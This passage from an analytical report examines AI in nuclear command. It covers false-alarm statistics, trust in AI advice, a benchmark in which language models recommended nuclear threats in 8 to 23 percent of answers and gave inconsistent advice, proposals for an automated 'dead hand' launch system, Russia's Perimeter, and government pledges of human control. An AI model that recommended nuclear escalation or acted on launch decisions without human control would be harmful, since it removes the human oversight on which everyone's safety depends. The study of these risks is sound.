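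In 10 million periods there would be 100 attacks, and the system would detect 99 of them. It would also give about 1,000 false alarms, so about 9 percent of its alarms (99 of roughly 1,099) would be real. The table shows what happens when one number changes.

| Situation | Chance of attack | False-alarm rate | Chance that an alarm is real |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 10,000 | About 9% |
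| Ten times fewer false alarms | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 100,000 | About 50% |
| Attack more likely | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 10,000 | About 91% |

Cutting false alarms would make warnings much more reliable, which supports the military's interest in AI that filters out errors. Better detection would help very little, since raising it from 99 to 100 percent would leave the chance that an alarm is real at 9 percent. Saltini, Mishra and Reiner (2025), in *Nuclear Command, Control & Communications (NC3)*, expect AI that combines data from several sensors to reduce false alarms and confirm real threats sooner. But even if false alarms fell tenfold, a president who launched on the alarm alone would be starting a nuclear war by mistake about half the time.

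In the last row, the alarm is more believable only because an attack was more likely to begin with; the equipment is no better than at the start. Leaders estimate that initial likelihood from politics and intelligence, and if they overestimate it in a tense week, they will put too much faith in a false alarm. Agahi makes the related point that AI may detect a launch well but lack the political and military context needed to judge whether it is a threat.

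The same problem affects the confidence scores that DIU wants its software to provide. The software would have to be trained partly on simulations. If half of the simulated cases were attacks, its scores would in effect be based on a 50 percent chance of attack. It could then rate the alarm in the first row as 99.99 percent likely to be real, when the correct figure is 9 percent. Engineers can correct for this if they know how likely an attack is, but nobody knows that with any precision.

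A false-alarm rate measured in peacetime may not hold in a crisis. Chatham House's *What happens if AI goes nuclear?* (2025) identifies the difference between peacetime and crisis data as a key obstacle to making AI safe for nuclear decisions. In a war, many conventional missiles might be in the air while the enemy jammed the radars, and the software's training data might include little that resembles those conditions.

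Checking satellites against radars, as NORAD does, makes warnings much more reliable as long as the two systems' errors are independent. Suppose that a satellite and a radar each have the original false-alarm rate of 1 in 10,000, and officers act only if both report an attack. Both would give false alarms together about once in 100 million periods, and a double alarm would be real 99.9 percent of the time. Now suppose that both feeds pass through one computer, which has a 1 in 100,000 chance of a fault that makes both show an attack. A double alarm would then be real only about half the time, even though the sensors are as accurate as before.

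The faults of 1979 and 1980 were of this kind, since both arose downstream of the sensors. Such a fault could also occur in an AI program that combines every feed. Officers would keep most of the benefit of separate sensors if they could still see each one's readings before the AI processed them.

### Do people trust the software too much?

Human review is a safeguard only if the reviewers can recognize bad advice. Kahn and colleagues tested this with 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, and 702 civilians of similar age from nine countries who had attended university. Participants had up to ten seconds to decide whether an aircraft was friendly or hostile from the shape of its wings and tail. In most trials, they then received advice that they were told came from an AI or a human analyst, and could change their answer. The main analysis used the easier trials, where participants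 could check the aircraft against a guide.

Cadets followed wrong AI advice in 3.9 percent of trials and civilians in 9.0 percent. Cadets rejected correct advice in about 44 percent and civilians in 45 percent. On the face of it, people reject good advice far more often than they accept bad advice, and military training helps only with accepting bad advice less often.

Both pairs of figures are easy to misread. Judging by the trial counts, the researchers seem to have divided the number of times participants followed wrong advice by all the easier trials with AI advice, right or wrong. When they looked only at trials with wrong advice and adjusted for differences between the groups, cadets followed it 8.3 percent of the time and civilians 18.2 percent. Advice counted as "rejected" whenever participants kept their original answer. That appears to include participants whose correct answers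 the AI agreed with, so 44 percent probably overstates distrust by a lot.

The cadets changed their answers nearly twice as often when told that the adviser had been extensively tested, while the civilians responded almost the same way to tested and untested advisers. Kahn and colleagues take this as a sign that cadets match their trust to the evidence, which is generally sensible. In the experiment, however, the advice was right or wrong at random, so the label had no bearing on its accuracy. An undeservedly high confidence score could mislead officers with the same habit.

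Identifying aircraft is also very different from assessing a nuclear attack. The participants could check the answer themselves, and nobody would die if they were wrong. An officer facing a missile warning may have only other sensors to check it against. The cadets had no experience of command, and the civilians had taken the survey three years earlier, before chatbots were common. The experiment could not test what people do when software gives no warning of a real attack.

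Kahn and colleagues cite earlier research in which people were more likely to trust software too much when it was consistently accurate than when its accuracy varied. A nuclear warning program that had been right for years might therefore get the least scrutiny when it failed. Too little trust can also be deadly. In 1988 the crew of the USS Vincennes rejected their combat system's correct identification of an Iranian airliner as civilian and shot it down, killing 290 people.

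### What language models recommend

If planners use language models to draft options, the models' tendencies could affect what reaches the president. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, August 2026) tested eight models from US and Chinese companies on 151 scenarios. In the 76 escalation scenarios, a model had to advise a nuclear-armed country to hold back, threaten or use conventional force, or threaten or use nuclear weapons. The researchers asked every question five times, with the options in a different order each time.

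The models chose a nuclear threat or nuclear use in 8 to 23 percent of their answers, depending on the model. Almost all of these were threats, and every model chose nuclear use less than 2 percent of the time. On average, the models picked a nuclear option 31 percent of the time when they advised North Korea and 10 percent when they advised the United States. This gap may partly reflect real differences in strategy, so it isn't necessarily a bias.

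The models' inconsistency is more worrying for anyone who wants to use them as advisers. All five answers matched for only 43 percent of the escalation questions. For 24 percent, a model recommended a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others. A commander who asked once could not know that asking again might produce the opposite advice.

Some of this variation comes from a setting that makes the models choose words partly at random. Engineers can lower that setting, which would make the answers more consistent but not better. Google's Gemini was the most consistent model on escalation and the most likely to recommend restraint, but it also recommended nuclear use more often than any other model.

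Earlier tests had produced more alarming results. In a simulation by Kenneth Payne, a scholar of strategy, AI models led opposing states through a crisis over many turns. Jensen and colleagues report that under pressure the models sometimes scaled back their violence but never made concessions or withdrew. In *Strategic nuclear war twice as likely to occur by accident*, a critic on the forum LessWrong objected that the simulation's random accidents could only make matters worse, and only after a game had reached the nuclear level. The rules therefore produced some of the escalation.

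The benchmark avoids that flaw but has other limits. It tests general-purpose models, not systems that any military has fielded. Jensen and colleagues did not put the same questions to human experts, so there is no human baseline for judging whether 8 or 23 percent is high. The models had to choose from a fixed list and could not ask for more information or consult an ally. Their makers have since released newer versions. A military system would have its own instructions, documents and safeguards, any of which could change its advice, so STRATCOM would have to test the exact system it planned to use and retest it after each update.

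## What promises of human control over launch do and do not cover

False alarms and unreliable advice would be less dangerous if a person always made the final decision to launch. Seven of the nine nuclear-armed states have promised something similar, but their promises cover different parts of the process. A few American analysts think that waiting for a human decision is itself dangerous.

### The case for an American dead hand

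Adam Lowther and Curtis McGiffin, who had helped design nuclear command courses for the Air Force, based their case in *America Needs a "Dead Hand"* (2019) on the shrinking time a president would have to respond. A hypersonic cruise missile, which flies at about five times the speed of sound, might strike within six minutes of launch. Stealthy cruise missiles can fly low, winding routes that radars miss.

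They proposed changing the order of the steps so that the president would decide in advance how to respond to each kind of attack. An AI system would then detect an attack, choose the matching response and direct the forces to carry it out. Lowther later called this "decide-detect-direct".

Lowther and McGiffin presented this as one of four options. The United States could instead build forces that would survive a first strike, such as missiles on trucks and trains. It could plan to strike first when intelligence showed an attack was coming. Or it could place missiles so close to its rivals that they had equally little time to react, in the hope that they would negotiate. Lowther and McGiffin said they cared more about solving the time problem than about which option the United States chose. They also admitted that AI often fails, and that it can't learn nuclear war through repeated play,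 the way a program learned the board game Go.

The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Strangelove redux* (2019) summarized the idea as giving AI "control over the launch button". Lowther (2019), in *The Big and Urgent Task of Revitalizing Nuclear Command, Control, and Communications*, replied that critics were attacking a straw man. He wrote that people also make mistakes under stress, and that the United States has avoided disaster through layers of safeguards, which an AI system would need too. In March 2024, the national security site War on the Rocks published the pair's restatement, *America Needs a Dead Hand More than Ever*.

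In *Whither Skynet?*, the weapons analyst Luke O'Brien (2019) rejected the premise that new weapons leave leaders less time to respond. He argued that Russia's new Avangard glide vehicle gives them more time because it is slower over a long flight than an ordinary intercontinental missile. Cruise missiles fired from submarines could reach Washington with little warning, but he noted that this was already true in the Cold War. O'Brien is probably right about total flight time. But a glide vehicle flies lower than a ballistic missile, so ground radars would detect it later, and officers might wait longer for a second source to confirm the satellite warning.

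Even if the time to respond is shrinking, there are less drastic remedies. O'Brien suggested mobile command posts, mid-air refueling for the next Air Force One and sealed instructions for submarine captains. Some US missile submarines are always at sea, so retaliation does not depend on firing within six minutes. He also doubted that the software would have an accurate picture of events. A Go program has the position of every piece on the board, but in a war the enemy would feed false data to some sensors and destroy others.

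Lin claims in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons* that no serious proposal would give a computer the launch decision. Lowther and McGiffin's proposal seems to contradict this, unless "serious" means supported by a government. They could answer that the president would still decide by approving a response in advance, but the computer would judge whether an attack was happening. In 1979, such a system might have launched missiles in response to a training tape that simulated an attack.

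### How Russia's Perimeter reportedly works

The usual precedent is Perimeter, a 1980s Soviet system often called Dead Hand. The best-known account is by the journalist David Hoffman, quoted in Warrior Maven's *This Might Be Russia's Scariest Doomsday Weapon*. Leaders who feared a nuclear attack would first switch the system on. If seismic sensors then detected nuclear explosions and all communications failed, duty officers in a deep bunker could launch command rockets, which would transmit launch orders to the nuclear missiles still in their silos.

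In this account, humans activate the system and fire the rockets. The machine establishes that the country has been hit and its leaders are out of contact, then passes launch authority to officers who would not normally have it.

Other descriptions leave the officers out. The Moscow Times (2020) cites reports that Perimeter would trigger launches automatically, and RAND describes it as allowing a launch without commands from national leaders at the time. Hoffman's account is more detailed and probably the better guide to the original design. The current design is less clear. According to Reader Supported News' *Never Give Artificial Intelligence the Nuclear Codes*, the commander of Russia's missile forces said in 2011 that Perimeter was on "combat duty", and a former commander said in 2018 that it had been improved but did not explain how. Some media reports claim that it now uses AI, but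 there is no public evidence to settle the question.

Perimeter is a weaker precedent for the American proposal than the shared nickname suggests. According to Hoffman, it waits for nuclear explosions, which are much harder to fake or mistake than a radar track. A leader who trusts it has less reason to launch on an uncertain warning, because retaliation will follow even if the leader dies. Lowther and McGiffin's system would act while the missiles were still in flight and choose the response itself. Perimeter still carries risks, and RAND treats a false indication of attack in the system as one of three main paths to an accidental nuclear war.

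### Would an automated threat be more believable?

A leader could also use a dead hand for aggression. A threat to start a nuclear war is hard to believe when carrying it out would be suicidal, but fear of dying would not stop a computer. A leader who hands it the decision may therefore seem less likely to be bluffing.

In *Delegating Destruction*, Schwartz and Horowitz (2026) tested this idea in Britain. Participants read that Russia had invaded Estonia in 2030 and would use nuclear weapons if NATO attacked its forces there with missiles or aircraft. In one version, Vladimir Putin kept control of the decision. In the other, an AI system would launch automatically if Russian sensors detected a NATO attack. The table shows how the automated threat changed the answers.

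| Participants | Belief that Russia would use nuclear weapons | Support for defying the threat |
|---|---|---|
| 800 members of the public, 2023 | 12 points higher | Lower; strong opposition to defying it rose from 11% to 20% |
| About 1,060 members of the public, 2024 | Higher | No statistically clear change |
| 117 members of Parliament, 2024 | No clear change; about 39% in both versions | About 9 points lower |

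Automation made the threat more believable to the public but not to the legislators, who still became less willing to defy it. Schwartz and Horowitz suggest that the legislators may have felt less sure of their estimates because nobody can bargain with a computer. The legislators may also have thought that backing down would be easier to justify to voters.

These results probably overstate what a real leader would gain. Participants read that British and American intelligence had confirmed the system was switched on, which would be very hard to establish in a crisis. The legislators saw both versions of the threat, so the contrast may have influenced them. In the first survey, between 42 and 47 percent of the public still favored defying Russia, depending on the version. Schwartz and Horowitz do not recommend building such a system. But a reckless leader might want even a small advantage,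 and a promise not to automate would mean giving it up.

### What governments have promised

The Arms Control Association's *"Human in the Loop" and Nuclear Weapons Use at a Glance* collects the official statements. Several come from papers for the review conferences of the Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty, the main agreement against the spread of nuclear weapons.

| Statement | Date | Main wording | What it covers |
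|---|---|---|---|
| US, British and French paper for the treaty review | August 2022 | "human control and involvement for all actions critical to informing and executing" decisions on nuclear use | Advice, decision and execution |
| Joe Biden and Xi Jinping | November 2024 | "human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons" | Decision |
| Section 1638 of the US defense act for fiscal 2025 | 2024 | AI should not compromise "requiring positive human actions in execution of decisions by the President" | Execution |
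| Chinese white paper on arms control | November 2025 | Humans must "take the ultimate responsibility", with weapons under human control "to prevent unauthorized actions" | Responsibility and unauthorized use |
| India, at the Conference on Disarmament | February 2026 | Nuclear decisions "will remain under human control" | Decision |
| US report for the treaty review | May 2026 | "a human 'in the loop' for informing and executing the President's decisions" | Advice and execution |
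| Russian report for the treaty review | May 2026 | Human judgment plays "a decisive role in the field of nuclear weapons" | Unclear |

Pakistan has said it supports human control over decisions to use nuclear weapons and has urged every nuclear power to endorse it. The association lists no statement from Israel or North Korea.

None of these statements is a treaty. Section 1638 is American law, but it states a policy on what AI "should not" do and does not plainly forbid anything. In 2023, Senator Edward Markey and Representative Ted Lieu proposed a stricter bill that would have barred federal spending on launching nuclear weapons with an autonomous system that lacked meaningful human control, but it did not become law.

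International texts are no stronger than the national pledges. The State Department's 2023 draft of a declaration on military AI repeated the promise of human control over informing and executing nuclear decisions, but the published version omits it, according to *Asserting Human Control to Reduce the Dangers of AI and Nuclear War* (Kimball, 2026). On December 1, 2025, the UN General Assembly adopted nonbinding resolution 80/23, which urges nuclear powers to publish policies ensuring that AI in nuclear command will not "autonomously initiate decisions" on nuclear use. It also asks them to put human control into practice, which most national pledges do not mention.

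### What the wording leaves out

The Biden–Xi statement covers only the last step, the decision to launch. Lin shows how little human control at that step could mean by imagining a chain of command in which AI processes the satellite and radar data, concludes that an attack is under way and sends the president a confident recommendation to launch. No human takes part until the president decides. A human would still be in the loop, but the president would have no other information with which to judge the advice, and automation bias would make the problem worse.

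Lin's chain is compatible with the Biden–Xi wording. It seems to violate the 2022 American, British and French promise, since assessing a warning is surely critical to informing the president. But Lin notes that governments have not made clear whether "the loop" includes the assessment of early-warning data. The Pentagon's 2012 definition is little help, because it concerns weapons that need a human operator to select and authorize targets, not a long chain of people and programs advising a president.

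The American wording has also changed slightly. In its 2022 nuclear policy review, the United States promised a human in the loop for "all actions critical to" informing and executing the president's decisions. The 2026 report still promises a human for informing and executing them, but omits the words "all actions critical to". If software assessed an attack and an officer merely passed the result to the president, Washington could argue that a human had been involved in informing the decision. The Arms Control Association treats the 2026 text as a reaffirmation, and the change may only have been meant to shorten the text.

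The difference could soon matter in practice, because the Defense Innovation Unit has requested warning software that feeds automated command systems directly. That request would be a good test of the promise of human control over launch. If the Pentagon said which assessments a person must make before the data goes any further, outsiders would know much better what the promise means.

A country can also keep its promise of human control and still leave people very little time to exercise it. In May 2025 India fired BrahMos cruise missiles at Pakistan, and one strike hit an air base near Pakistan's nuclear command centers. Su, Wan and colleagues (2025) report in *Pragmatic Approaches to Governance at the Artificial Intelligence–Nuclear Nexus* that an adviser to Pakistan's prime minister later said the country had only 30 to 45 seconds to assess whether an incoming missile carried a nuclear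 warhead.

### How China and Russia see human control

Chinese and American officials may not mean the same thing by "nuclear command." Su and colleagues found that in China the term refers mainly to the software for technical command systems, which is much narrower than the US definition. A shared promise about "command and control" could therefore apply to different equipment in each country.

Some Chinese experts share the Western concern about opaque software. Lu Chuanying, a specialist in internet governance, warned that AI in nuclear control systems could leave officials doubting its conclusions in an emergency. Other Chinese experts worry more about American AI. Researchers at Tsinghua University in Beijing wrote that China and Russia increasingly fear technology for tracking mobile missile launchers, because it could threaten their ability to retaliate. In this view, a US promise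 to keep humans in control of launch decisions does not cover the most dangerous use of AI.

That fear could also lead China to respond faster. US officials have cited China's new missile silos as evidence that it may be moving toward launch on warning. Yang Chengjun, a retired officer of China's missile force, said in 2020 that China could react "within a few minutes" and retaliate before enemy warheads landed. His claim is hard to reconcile with China's usual practice of storing warheads apart from their launchers. But if he is right, the quality of the warning would matter almost as much as who makes the final decision.

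Experts in Russia broadly agree that humans should remain central to decisions on nuclear use, according to Western studies that Su and colleagues cite, including one for the European Leadership Network, a security think tank. The Russian government accepts human control as an important limit on military AI in general. But in 2024 it told the United Nations that it opposed using the phrase "meaningful human control" in international agreements, because the phrase has no clear legal definition.

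Lin prefers that phrase because it makes governments think about what the human is supposed to do. Russia has a point about the missing definition, and Su and colleagues also found that states have no shared understanding of the main terms. But the "decisive role" in Russia's own pledge is no clearer. The pledge would permit Perimeter as Hoffman describes it, since leaders switch the system on and officers fire the rockets. It might also permit a version without the officers, if Moscow considered switching the system on the decisive act.

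### Can rivals check a promise?

Daryl Kimball, who directs the Arms Control Association, calls the human-in-the-loop principle necessary but insufficient. He wants nuclear powers to build "firebreaks" into their command systems, which would stop any step toward nuclear use until a human approved it. For example, AI that helps with warning would have no physical connection to launch systems. He would also keep AI out of choosing nuclear targets, in advance or during a war, which would restrict some of the faster planning that STRATCOM wants.

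In *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror* (2026), Kimball adds regular reports by military officials and independent audits. He cites a July 2026 appeal from Rome in which Nobel laureates, technologists and nuclear experts called on governments to act now against the reckless use of AI in nuclear operations. As of that month, the Arms Control Association knew of no active talks among the major nuclear powers on enforcing human control. Su and colleagues blame the slow progress partly on strategic interests and uncertainty about where the technology is heading, citing the Future of Life Institute, which works on risks from advanced technology.

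Verification is the hardest problem. Lin points out that satellites can photograph missile silos and submarines under construction, but they can't show what software a computer is running. Inspectors would have to examine the code in use, and a government that wanted to cheat could disguise the code's purpose. He concludes that nobody could verify a limit on AI in nuclear command. Firebreaks might be somewhat easier to inspect, since confirming that a cable is missing is simpler than checking a million lines of code. But no nuclear power is likely to let a rival's inspectors into its command centers, and the inspectors couldn't be sure that the cable would stay disconnected after they left.

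Some promises are worth keeping even if nobody can check them. Lin separates the risks a country creates for itself from the threats it faces from a rival's AI. If the United States keeps AI away from launch authority, it lowers the chance that its own software will start a war, whatever Russia does. Governments can therefore adopt firebreaks and publish their rules for warning software without waiting for a treaty. A promise not to use AI to hunt submarines is different, because a country that keeps it may lose an advantage to one that cheats.

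A leader who wants to use an automated threat as leverage would have less reason to keep a promise of human control over launch. But to frighten an opponent, the leader would have to reveal the system, which would expose the broken promise without any inspection. A system meant only to guarantee retaliation could stay hidden. The Soviet Union, for example, did not announce Perimeter when it put the system into service.
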